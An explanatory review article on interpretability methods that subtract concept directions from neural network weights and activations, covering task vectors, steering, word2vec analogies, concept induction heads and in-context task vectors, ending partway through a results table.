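# Subtracting concept directions from neural network weights and activations

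## Weights, activations and what a subtraction cancels

A concept direction is a list of numbers that researchers treat as representing a task, a trait or an idea inside a neural network. They usually compute it by taking a network in two conditions that differ in the concept, such as before and after training on toxic comments, or while processing truthful and then deceptive text, and subtracting the weights or activations in one condition from those in the other. They hope that whatever the two conditions share cancels, leaving the concept. They can then add the remainder to a network to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept. Whether the remainder actually represents the concept has to be tested, and the answer depends heavily on which condition was subtracted.

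### Two places to subtract

A neural network's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 175 billion of them. The network's activations are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. "An activation" means the whole vector of numbers at a given layer and a given position in the text.

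Most of the networks in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream, which is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that a researcher adds halfway up is available to every layer above. Because the maps are linear, one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices around it to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself,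 which is why researchers look for directions instead.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained ("pre-trained") network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) subtract the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned weights, entry by entry, and call the result a task vector, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. By definition, adding τ to the pre-trained weights at full strength gives the fine-tuned model. The interesting cases are subtracting τ, adding it at another strength, or adding it to a different model.

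A full task vector has as many entries as the network has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a way to fine-tune a network by training far fewer entries. It freezes an old weight matrix W₀ and learns only the change to it, as a product BA of two thin matrices. For a single matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288 by 12,288, the full change has about 151 million entries. If B has 4 columns and A has 4 rows, they have 98,304 entries in total. The layer's output for an input x becomes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged network, and subtracting BA at any time recovers W₀. LoRA training produces the weight difference directly, so nobody has to compute it afterward. But the method limits the rank of that difference in advance, which matters when interpreting any later measurement of the rank.

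*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classes editing weights and editing activations as two ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the model persistently and is hard to undo, whereas steering adds a vector to activations while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when the addition stops. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because all the weights of a network, laid end to end, also form one very long vector. Everything below about lengths and angles therefore applies to both.

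### Lengths, angles and chance

The norm of a vector x, written |x|, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing a vector by its norm gives a unit vector, which has the same direction and length 1. The dot product x·y multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and their cosine similarity is x·y / (|x||y|). The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways, and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles).

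The square of the cosine between two vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) describes a cosine of 0.1 as one vector explaining 10% of another, but the share of squared length is only 1%. The 1% figure is the better one to use because the squared lengths of a vector's orthogonal parts add up to its total squared length.

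What counts as a small cosine depends on the number of dimensions. In the plane, two random directions can easily make any angle. In thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular, and the argument is short. Take one of two random unit vectors and turn the axes until it lies along the first of them. The cosine is now just the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector's d squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, which gives the coordinate a typical size of 1/√d, with plus and minus equally likely. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) works this out for 384 dimensions: a typical cosine of 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees to either side of a right angle. (Luisto gives 1/√n as the expected value of the cosine. It is the typical size; the mean is zero.)

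LLaMA-2 7B, a mid-sized open model, has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, in absolute value, and would have one as large as 0.1 less than once in a hundred million tries. A cosine of 0.1 between two directions in such a model is therefore very unlikely to be an accident, but the overlap is still very small, since one direction accounts for only 1% of the other's squared length. Papers that report only one of these facts can mislead.

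A space of d dimensions has at most d exactly orthogonal directions, but if we allow a small fixed deviation from 90 degrees, the number of available directions grows at least exponentially with d. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains this and cautions that the geometric possibility does not prove that a trained model uses all those directions.

Vectors from language models often do not look random. The 1/√d result holds for vectors that average to zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states this condition as removing the dominant mean. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in 13 models. They averaged 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT. Both models have 768 dimensions, so random vectors would give cosines scattered around zero with a typical size of 0.04. RoBERTa base, which has the same width,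 averaged only 0.02, so the effect is not universal.

The averages are probably high because all the embeddings share a component. If the embeddings had equal lengths and were otherwise orthogonal, an average cosine of 0.27 would mean that the shared component made up about a quarter of each one's squared length. These embeddings come from before the first layer, so the figures may not hold for activations in later layers. But subtraction is well suited to vectors that have a large component in common and differ only slightly.

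### Three operations that go by one name

When researchers talk of subtracting a concept they may mean any of three calculations, and it pays to keep them apart.

One kind of subtraction takes the difference of two vectors, which does not yet change the model. The simplest version that *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes runs two contrasting prompts through the model, records the activation at one layer for each, and subtracts one from the other. With many prompts on each side, one subtracts the average activations, which gives a difference of means. *Selective Steering* (2026) writes this as μ_pos − μ_neg and divides it by its length to get a unit direction, which this report calls r.

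Another kind of subtraction moves an activation h against a direction r, replacing h with h − αr, where the researcher picks the strength α. This is the same as adding a steering vector with a negative strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes that addition as x + αd. Negating a task vector, θ − λτ, makes the same kind of move in weights.

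Projecting a direction r out of an activation h, which gives h − (h·r)r, is usually called directional ablation. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents it under that name alongside activation addition. Directional ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, because the dot product h·r measures how much of r the activation has and the formula removes that amount.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference between moving activations against a direction and projecting that direction out. Let r = (1, 0), and take two activations, (4, 3) and (1, 3), which differ only along r. Moving against r with α = 2 turns them into (2, 3) and (−1, 3). They are still 3 apart, so a later layer can distinguish them as well as before. Projecting r out turns both into (0, 3), which removes the difference between them. No single α can do this, because moving shifts both activations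 by the same amount. With α = 4, the first becomes (0, 3), but the second becomes (−3, 3).

The sign and length of r also affect projection and moving differently. Reversing the sign of r does not change the result of projection, but it makes moving against r go towards the concept instead of away from it. Projection needs r to have length 1. With r = (2, 0), the formula sends (4, 3) to (−12, 3) instead of (0, 3). *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) therefore normalises the difference before projecting it out at all token positions and layers. Moving does not require normalisation. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps the original length, so that α multiplies a vector whose size comes from the data. The same value of α may therefore not be comparable between papers.

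### The additive model

Why should a subtraction isolate anything? The usual argument assumes that a vector is a sum of parts. Write the two vectors as

A = s + a + n_A

B = s + b + n_B

where s is the part they share, a and b are the parts specific to each, and the n's are noise, meaning accidents of the particular examples or the particular training run. For activations, s might contain the grammar, the topic and the format of the prompt. For two models fine-tuned from the same start, it contains the pre-trained weights and anything that both rounds of training taught. Subtract, and

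A − B = (a − b) + (n_A − n_B).

The shared part is gone, however large it was. The noise is not: independent noises do not cancel, and their squared lengths add.

Suppose, for example, that all the parts are orthogonal, with s of length 3, a and b of length 1, and each noise term of length 0.5. The squared length of A is 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 10.25, so its cosine with a is 1/√10.25 = 0.31. The cosine between A and B is 9/10.25 = 0.88, so the two vectors look nearly identical. Their difference, A − B, has squared length 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Its cosine with a − b is √(2/2.5) = 0.89, and its cosine with a alone is 1/√2.5 = 0.63, compared with 0.31 for A. If B is neutral, so that b = 0, the squared length of the difference falls to 1.5 and its cosine with a rises to 0.82.

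Researchers seldom stop at one pair. If they average over 16 pairs with independent noise, each noise shrinks to a quarter of its length, and the cosines become those in the last column:

| Vector | Compared with | One pair | Average of 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | a | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| A − B | a − b | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| A − B | a | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| A − B, where b = 0 | a | 0.82 | 0.98 |

More data barely improves A alone, because s is the obstacle there. It brings the difference very close to a − b, but the cosine between the difference and a stays below 0.71. This is because b makes up half of the squared length of a − b, and more data doesn't remove b because it is signal rather than noise.

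The subtraction gives a contrast, so its meaning depends on the choice of B. Ostermann and colleagues mention "Love" and "Hate" as a typical pair of contrasting prompts. Both words express strong feeling, so strong feeling is part of s and cancels, and the difference points from hate to love. If a neutral word replaces "Hate", the strong feeling stays in the difference. Neither vector is wrong, but it would be odd to call both "the love direction" without explaining how they differ.

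A neutral B is hard to find because every word has a specific part of its own. *Steering Awareness* therefore subtracts the mean activation for 152 neutral words from the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. In the additive model, the average of 152 unrelated specific parts of length 1 is a vector of length 0.08, which is close enough to b = 0 for most purposes.

The model can fail in at least two ways. The shared part may differ between the two sides. If B has only two thirds of it, a length of 2 where A has 3, then a leftover of length 1 stays in the difference. This leftover is the same length as a, and averaging will not remove it. Any unintended property that goes along with the concept, such as the length or tone of the prompts, also stays in the difference after averaging.

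Subtraction can also fail because the parts may not add. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) decomposes an activation more carefully, into an overall mean, a part for each of three input factors, and further parts for their interactions. A difference between two conditional averages cancels the overall mean exactly, as the additive argument says. But in the paper's example, the quantity to steer is the difference between two of the inputs, and the parts for the single factors all average to zero, so any remaining direction has to come from the interactions. More generally, if a concept's contribution depends on the rest of the input, there is no single vector a to find. The subtraction still returns the average contribution over the inputs the researcher used, but that average may not fit any of them well.

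### Four tests of a clean difference

The algebra cannot say which of these cases one is in, since the subtraction always yields something. That takes experiments. As a working definition, a difference is clean if it passes four tests:

1. Moving a model along the difference changes the target concept in the expected direction, and by more than a random vector of the same size does.
2. The same move leaves control behaviour, meaning behaviour that has nothing to do with the concept, roughly where it was.
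3. A researcher who repeats the recipe on fresh data gets nearly the same direction again.
4. The difference works on kinds of input that played no part in building it, or in other models.

The first pair follows the design of Ilharco and colleagues, who measured each edited model on target tasks and control tasks, and compared the task vector with a random vector of the same magnitude in every layer. Any sufficiently large edit will disturb a network, so the random vector is needed to tell whether an effect depends on the edit's direction or only on its size. The control tasks guard against mistaking general damage for success, since a model that can no longer produce sensible text won't produce toxic text either.

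Similarly, Ostermann and colleagues include reliability, specificity and generalisation among their eight criteria for judging any adaptation method. From their reading of the literature, they rate steering with differences as good on reliability and mixed on generalisation, though they call these ratings indicative, not definitive. By reliability they mean stable behaviour, while the third test above is narrower and requires the direction itself to reappear.

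Recurrence is probably the easiest of the four to over-interpret. In the worked example, two differences, each from a different single pair, would have a cosine of 2/2.5 = 0.80. If an unintended property of length 1 were added to the A side both times, the cosine would rise to 3/3.5 = 0.86. A flaw in the recipe recurs as reliably as the concept does, so agreement between repeated runs is evidence against noise but not against a confound.

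Testing a subtraction in other models also takes care. A task vector can only be applied to a network of the same architecture, because it is subtracted weight by weight, and Ilharco and colleagues used only models that started from the same pre-trained weights. Activation directions are hard to transfer because the residual stream can be rotated freely. Two separately trained models could represent a concept in the same way up to a rotation, and a direction copied number by number from one to the other would then do nothing useful. Such a failure may be due more to the copying than to the direction.

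## Analogy arithmetic with word vectors, hidden states and in-context tasks

The best-known subtraction of this kind predates the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to predict which words occur near one another, and kept the vector each network learned for each word. These vectors are called word embeddings, and the method became known as word2vec. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, whereas a language model's activation for a word changes with the surrounding text. Mikolov had found earlier that if you take the vector for "king", subtract the vector for "man" and add the vector for "woman", the nearest word is "queen".

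### The parallelogram

The claim that king − man + woman ≈ queen is equivalent to king − man ≈ queen − woman. If the two differences are equal, the four word vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

Suppose that each word has three coordinates, for royalty, gender and everything else. Let man = (1, 1, 0), woman = (1, 2, 0), king = (5, 1, 0) and queen = (5, 2, 0). Subtracting man from woman cancels what they share and leaves the offset (0, 1, 0). Adding the offset to king gives (5, 2, 0), which equals queen.

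Real words have associations of their own. If "queen" also occurs in texts about bees, chess and a rock band, its vector might be (5, 2, 1.5). The sum king − man + woman is still (5, 2, 0), which is 1.5 away from queen but only 1 away from king, so the nearest word is king.

The sum king − man + woman can easily land closer to king than to queen. Its distance from king is the length of the offset woman − man, and its distance from queen is the gap by which the parallelogram fails to close. The sum is closer to queen only if that gap is shorter than the offset, and offsets between similar words tend to be short.

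Mikolov and colleagues tested the method on 19,544 questions covering 14 relations, such as capitals, currencies, comparatives and plurals. An answer counted as correct only if the word nearest the computed vector was exactly the expected one. Their best model, with 1,000 dimensions and 6 billion words of training text, got 65.6% right. Its mistakes were the kind expected of a method that learns from which words appear near each other. In examples from a smaller model, "copper is to Cu as uranium is to" was completed with "plutonium", and "Microsoft is to Windows as IBM is to" with "Linux".

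### Why co-occurrence produces parallelograms

Nobody trained these networks to do analogies, so the result needs an explanation. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg supplied the first half in 2014, as Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst recount in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018). The skip-gram version of word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context to other words. If training succeeds perfectly, the dot product of the vector for x and the context vector for c is

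x·c = log [p(x, c) / (p(x)p(c))] − log k,

where the first term, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more often than chance the two words occur together, and k is a training setting. Now subtract the same expression for another word y:

(x − y)·c = log [p(c|x) / p(c|y)].

The log k and the overall frequency of c have cancelled. The difference between two word vectors therefore measures how much more often each context word occurs near one word than near the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, an analogy such as king − queen = man − woman holds exactly when these ratios match for every context word. For example, if "beard" occurs eight times as often near "king" as near "queen", it must also occur eight times as often near "man" as near "woman".

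They also derive a condition that is easier to measure. For each pair of words, they multiply the chance of finding the first near the second by the chance of finding the second near the first, and take the logarithm. The squared distance between the two vectors falls linearly as this value rises, so all the pairs in an exact analogy must have the same value. On vectors trained on Wikipedia, relations whose pairs had more similar values got higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the variance of the values. Accuracy was 95.4% for capitals of common countries and 9.2% for currencies. But a currency and its country occurred together a median of 19 times, compared with about 3,400 for those capitals and their countries. Rare pairs have unreliable counts and badly trained vectors, so rarity alone could produce much of the correlation.

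The theorem depends on idealised conditions. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) objects that typical embeddings have far too few dimensions to reproduce the table of word statistics exactly, and that the proof requires all words to recur near themselves with the same probability, which they do not. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) points out that in more than two dimensions, a figure with equal opposite sides need not be a parallelogram. The current version of the theorem adds that the four words must lie in one plane. This still allows a crossed, bow-tie figure, so it is safer to treat the condition as necessary than as sufficient.

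Allen and Hospedales offer a different account, based on paraphrase. "King" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if the words around "king" are distributed like the words around "man" and "royal" when both occur. They prove that the vector for "king" then equals the sum of the vectors for "man" and "royal", plus error terms. One error term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far "man" and "royal" depend on each other statistically. An analogy holds when adding and subtracting the same words turns "man" into "king" and "woman" into "queen". This account makes clear where an analogy may fail, but Ethayarajh and colleagues object that it offers no systematic evidence that the mapping holds in practice.

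Both accounts explain embeddings whose dot products track co-occurrence, but they don't imply that a large language model's activations should behave the same way.

### The excluded words

Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that they exclude the words in the question when they search for the nearest neighbour. In the example above, king is nearest to the sum, so the search returns the correct answer, queen, only because king is excluded.

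Tal Linzen centred his criticism on this in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016). If a solver's rules help it reach the right answer, its success is poor evidence about the geometry of the vectors. *Cross-lingual Word Analogies using Linear Transformations between Semantic Spaces* (2018) cites his finding that the answer is sometimes the nearest neighbour of one of the question's words. In the example, queen lies 1.8 from king, so if no other word is closer to king, one can answer the question by looking up king's nearest neighbour and ignoring "man" and "woman".

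The objection doesn't affect the algebra, which concerns the vectors and not the scoring. If the ratios match, the four word vectors form a parallelogram. But the headline accuracies can't show how often this happens, because they also count cases where the correct word just happens to be the nearest one left after the exclusions. A fair control would apply the same exclusion rule to king alone and count only the improvement from adding the offset.

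One result from 2013 suggests that the offset does contribute. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points. A solver that only looked up the neighbours of "king" would gain nothing, because those neighbours don't depend on the examples. The gain is some evidence for a shared direction, but not proof, because averaging also removes noise from the offset, and a less noisy offset is less likely to push the search away from a neighbour that was already correct.

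Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the parallelogram model of analogy with human judgments of how similar two relations are. The model captured some relations better than others, and they argue that part of the mismatch comes from the geometry of vector spaces and that better training would not fix that part.

### Concept heads and token heads

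A language model's activation for the word "boat" holds much more information than the word2vec vector does. Besides meaning, it encodes spelling, rhyme and grammar, because the model may need any of these to predict the next token. Subtracting one word's activation from another's also subtracts this extra information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used parts of the open model Llama-2-7b that copy text to try to separate meaning from spelling before doing the arithmetic.

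An attention head is a component of a transformer layer that moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Some heads, called induction heads, copy text that appeared earlier. If a text has contained "windowpane" and reaches "window" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "pane" and makes "pane" more likely to come next. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy the next token, whatever it is, while others copy whole words. They call the first kind token induction heads and the second kind concept induction heads.

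To find the concept heads, they used names that the model splits into several tokens. They wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the random tokens, so that a model would predict the name next. A second prompt had different random tokens and no name in its first half, so it contained nothing to copy. They took one head's output at the last repeated token of the first prompt, put it into the second, and measured whether the probability of the name's *second* token rose. A head that raises the probability of a token two places ahead is probably carrying the entire name. To find token heads, they replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

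Disabling heads in Llama-2-7b confirmed that concept heads and token heads have different functions. Without its top concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Disabling the top token heads instead left it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. With 32 token heads disabled, it tended to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat word for word.

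The researchers also took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translates Spanish into Italian and put them into one that translates Japanese into Chinese. According to slides by Feucht (2026), *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, the model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy at Japanese–Chinese translation.

### Arithmetic through a lens

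Each attention head has a matrix V that reads from the residual stream and a matrix O that writes back into it. The product OV determines what the head would write if it attended fully to a given position. Feucht, Wallace and Bau add up these products for the top 80 concept heads:

L = Σ OV.

They call L the concept lens. A token lens uses the top 80 token heads instead. To test country–capital analogies, they put "She travelled to" before each place name and record the activation at the name's last token in a chosen layer. They then multiply each activation by L and check whether Athens − Greece + China is closest to Beijing.

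Because the lens L is linear, transforming the words and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting and then transforming. The lens therefore affects only how much each direction counts in the search for the nearest word. In the example with "queen", a matrix that erased the third coordinate would remove the word's bee and rock band meanings, and the sum would match "queen" exactly.

For capitals, the raw activations gave the right answer 47% of the time and the concept lens 80%, matching the model's accuracy when it is prompted with five worked examples. For analogies such as code − coding = dance − dancing, the project page by Feucht, Wallace and Bau gives about 30% for raw activations and about 80% with the token lens. In general, the concept lens helped with meaning and the token lens with changes of spelling. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked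 for plural verbs, perhaps because verb endings have more to do with agreement than meaning.

Linzen's objection applies less to this experiment because the search includes the question's own words. For present participles, the wrong answers were often one of those words. But the candidates are only the words in each task's dataset, which makes the search far easier than one over a full vocabulary. The comparison between lenses is more reliable than the absolute figures, since every lens has the same candidates. As a further control, the researchers summed the OV matrices of *all* heads. The targeted lenses beat this sum on most of the word2vec tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

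No lens can make analogy arithmetic work for a relation that doesn't fit a parallelogram. Opposites are one example. If adding an offset r turns "possible" into "impossible", and adding r again turns "impossible" back into "possible", then 2r = 0 and the two words have the same vector. Many-to-one relations fail similarly, because one offset cannot take both "remember" and "rabbit" to "R" unless those two words have the same vector.

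The word "subspace" in the paper's title also needs a qualification. The paper reports that the lens has full rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A single head's OV matrix has low rank, contributing up to 128 directions in Llama-2-7b, but 80 heads together can easily fill all 4,096. Feucht concludes in her slides that the lens "can't be projecting onto a true subspace", which would mean keeping the part of each activation that lies in a small "semantic subspace" and discarding the rest.

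Feucht and colleagues then kept only the strongest directions of each lens and set the others to zero. With 256 directions left, a sixteenth of the total, accuracy was about the same as before. The useful information therefore fits into a much smaller space. But because accuracy did not improve, the lens does not work by cutting out the remaining directions. It more likely works by changing the relative weight of the directions it keeps.

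### Vectors that carry a task

In the analogies so far, a researcher supplies the relation as a difference between two words. A language model can also infer a relation from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", it continues with "light". Two groups found in 2023 that they could extract the task from such a prompt as a single vector.

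Roee Hendel and colleagues used the activation at the last arrow, partway up the network. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how one runs a prompt with examples, saves the activation at its final arrow, and inserts it at the same place in a new prompt without examples, such as "big →". The model then tends to answer "small". This in-context task vector shares only its name with the task vectors in weights of Ilharco and colleagues. In Dong and colleagues' tests across five groups of tasks, Llama-13B answered about 10% of questions correctly without examples and 72% with an inserted vector.

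Eric Todd and colleagues built what they call a function vector for each task. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the task, selected the heads that contributed most to producing the right answer, and summed those heads' averages. They then added the resulting vector to the residual stream of a new prompt.

Function vectors represent the task separately from the word it is applied to, at least in translation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues took the outputs of the function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt and put them into a German-to-Russian one. The model then translated the same German word into English instead of Russian. Moving the outputs of concept heads changed the word but not the output language. The separation isn't total, since in each of the two Llama models they studied, the same head ranks first as both a function-vector head and a concept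 head.

Neither recipe subtracts anything, so in the additive model an in-context task vector is A rather than A − B. It still contains whatever all such prompts share, including the arrow and the layout. This probably does little harm when the new prompt has the same layout and the vector replaces the activation there. It would matter more when comparing the vectors for two tasks, because the shared features would make them look similar regardless of the tasks.

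Todd and colleagues tested addition and subtraction on sets of four tasks related like the terms of an analogy. In one example, they added the vector for "repeat the last item" to the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", then subtracted the vector for "repeat the first item". The result should be a vector for "give the capital of the last country". This arithmetic worked for some combinations of tasks and much less well for others.

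Jack Merullo and colleagues found that later layers of GPT-2 Medium produce a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to it. Feucht and colleagues, who cite this work on the project page for the lenses, speculate that this is the same vector as Athens − Greece seen through the concept lens, but they have not shown it.

### What one inserted vector can't do

Dong and colleagues propose that an inserted task vector acts as a single worked example, made by blending the examples in the original prompt. Their argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention. Let the examples have input vectors xᵢ and output vectors yᵢ. For a new input x, one layer of such a model predicts, up to a constant,

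y = Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The prediction is the sum of the known outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. With several different examples, different inputs can lead to outputs in different directions. If one blended example with input x̄ and output ȳ replaces them, the prediction becomes ȳ(x̄·x), which is always a multiple of ȳ, so the map from inputs to outputs has rank one.

A map of this kind can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose it sends x to y and y back to x. Both are then multiples of ȳ, so x = cy for some number c. Applying the map to both sides gives y = cx = c²y, so c is 1 or −1.

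This suggests a test. Dong and colleagues took ordinary tasks and mixed them with their reverses, so that a single prompt might contain both "a → A" and "B → b". The model has to turn lower case into upper case and upper case into lower. They compared normal prompting, with ten examples, and an inserted task vector in Llama-7B:

| Task | One way: prompt | One way: vector | Both ways: prompt | Both ways: vector |
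|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower ↔ upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present ↔ gerund | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English ↔ French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present ↔ past | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The letter case result is the most convincing. Normal prompting is perfect in both directions, while the task vector gets the letter right but picks its case roughly at random. The results for French and the past tense are harder to interpret, because normal prompting also does badly once the directions are mixed. The task vector still works for antonyms, as the theory predicts if a word and its antonym are roughly opposite vectors. This result also shows that an in-context task vector isn't just an offset that the model adds to a word, since an offset cannot handle opposites at all.

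Taken literally, though, the rank-one argument would also rule out a task that the vector performs well. If every output were a multiple of ȳ, the vector could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", which it does with 91% accuracy. The real model must be using a mapping mostly learned in training, which the inserted vector selects. The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim, that one vector can select a mapping but works poorly for specifying two opposite mappings and the rule for choosing between them.

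A comparison with real examples supports the same conclusion. In Llama-13B, a prompt with one ordinary example scored 56% on grammatical tasks and 58% on translation, while an inserted vector with no example scored 85% and 74%. If the vector is equivalent to a single example, it is much more informative than the ones people write.

Dong and colleagues also tried inserting a different vector at every arrow in a prompt that still had some examples. If a shortage of vectors were the main problem, this should have raised accuracy on the two-way tasks considerably. With four examples, accuracy on those tasks rose only from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5% with several. Adding the four examples had already raised it from 50.7% to 70.4%.

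## Task vectors in weights: negation, addition and the conditions for both

An in-context task vector acts only while the model processes a prompt. The task vectors τ = θ_ft − θ_pre of Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the method, change the model itself. Every edit has the form

θ_new = θ + λτ,

where θ is the model they want to edit and λ is the strength. Starting from the pre-trained weights, values of λ between 0 and 1 give models on the straight line to the fine-tuned weights. Negative values continue that line on the other side of the pre-trained model, to weights that no training run produced. There is no general reason to expect a working model there, so whether negation works has to be settled by experiment.

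### Negation

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written labels. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, car models and satellite images. They then subtracted each task vector from the original model and measured accuracy on the target task and on ImageNet, a broad image benchmark used as the control.

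To choose λ, they tried 21 values from 0 to 1 and kept the highest one that left the model with at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The small loss on ImageNet is therefore built into the procedure. The actual finding is how far the target tasks fall at that price. For ViT-L/14, the largest of three CLIP models, the average accuracies were:

| Model | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
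| Pre-trained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector lowers ImageNet accuracy by exactly as much as the task vector, but it lowers accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points instead of 45.8. So the effect on the target tasks depends on the direction of the edit and not just on its size.

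Gradient ascent, training the model to make more errors on the target task, ruins the model. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the strength of the task vector but used gradient ascent at full strength. In an appendix, they scaled gradient ascent down by moving only part of the way from the pre-trained weights to the gradient-ascent weights, and got a better trade-off than negation gave. The table is good evidence that task vectors have a meaningful direction, but not that negation is the best way to make a model forget.

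Negation worked less well on some tasks. It cut accuracy on digits from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on SUN397, a set of scenes such as churches and towers, only fell from 68.3% to 50.8%. Removing the overlapping classes from ImageNet made little difference, so the similarity between the scenes and the control images probably isn't the reason. A better predictor was how much fine-tuning had helped. If fine-tuning barely improves a model, the task vector doesn't point clearly towards better performance, nor its opposite towards worse. Ilharco and colleagues accept the limitation that negation is less effective the more strongly a model already shows a behaviour, although strong behaviours are often the ones people most want to remove.

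For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the task vector, and ran a toxicity classifier on 1,000 generated texts. As a control, they measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia articles and used the largest λ that raised it by no more than 0.5. The share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector left the share at 4.8%. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced it to 1.8% and raised perplexity to 17.2.

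The effect shrinks in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, negation reduced the share of toxic texts from 3.7% to 2.5%, and a random vector reduced it to 3.2%. The difference between negation and the random vector is seven texts in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Part of the task vector presumably also encodes the style of online comments, toxic or not. Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another might cancel that part.

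### Addition and analogies

Adding task vectors can also produce a single model for several tasks. Ilharco and colleagues divide the accuracy of such a model on each task by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned for that task alone, and call this normalised accuracy. Models built from two task vectors had a normalised accuracy of 98.9% on average, and the best model built from all eight reached 91.2%. At λ = 0.5, adding two task vectors is the same as averaging the two fine-tuned models, since θ_pre + 0.5(τ₁ + τ₂) = 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂).

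Adding other people's task vectors helped less. For each of four text classification tasks, the researchers searched 427 models published online and added the most useful task vector. This raised average accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

Analogies combine addition with subtraction. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should approximate τ_D, just as king − man + woman approximates queen. Suppose that someone has Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned one model to classify the Amazon reviews and two more simply to predict the text of Amazon and Yelp reviews. They then estimated a task vector for classifying Yelp reviews:

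τ_Yelp sentiment ≈ τ_Amazon sentiment + (τ_Yelp text − τ_Amazon text).

In the additive model, whatever the two text-prediction runs have in common cancels in the bracket. What remains is the difference between Yelp text and Amazon text, which should adapt the Amazon classifier to Yelp. They tried this in both directions with three sizes of T5, a language model that turns one text into another:

| Target and model | Trained on the other site's labels | Analogy | Trained on the target's labels |
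|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, small | 88.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| Yelp, base | 92.3% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Yelp, large | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| Amazon, small | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
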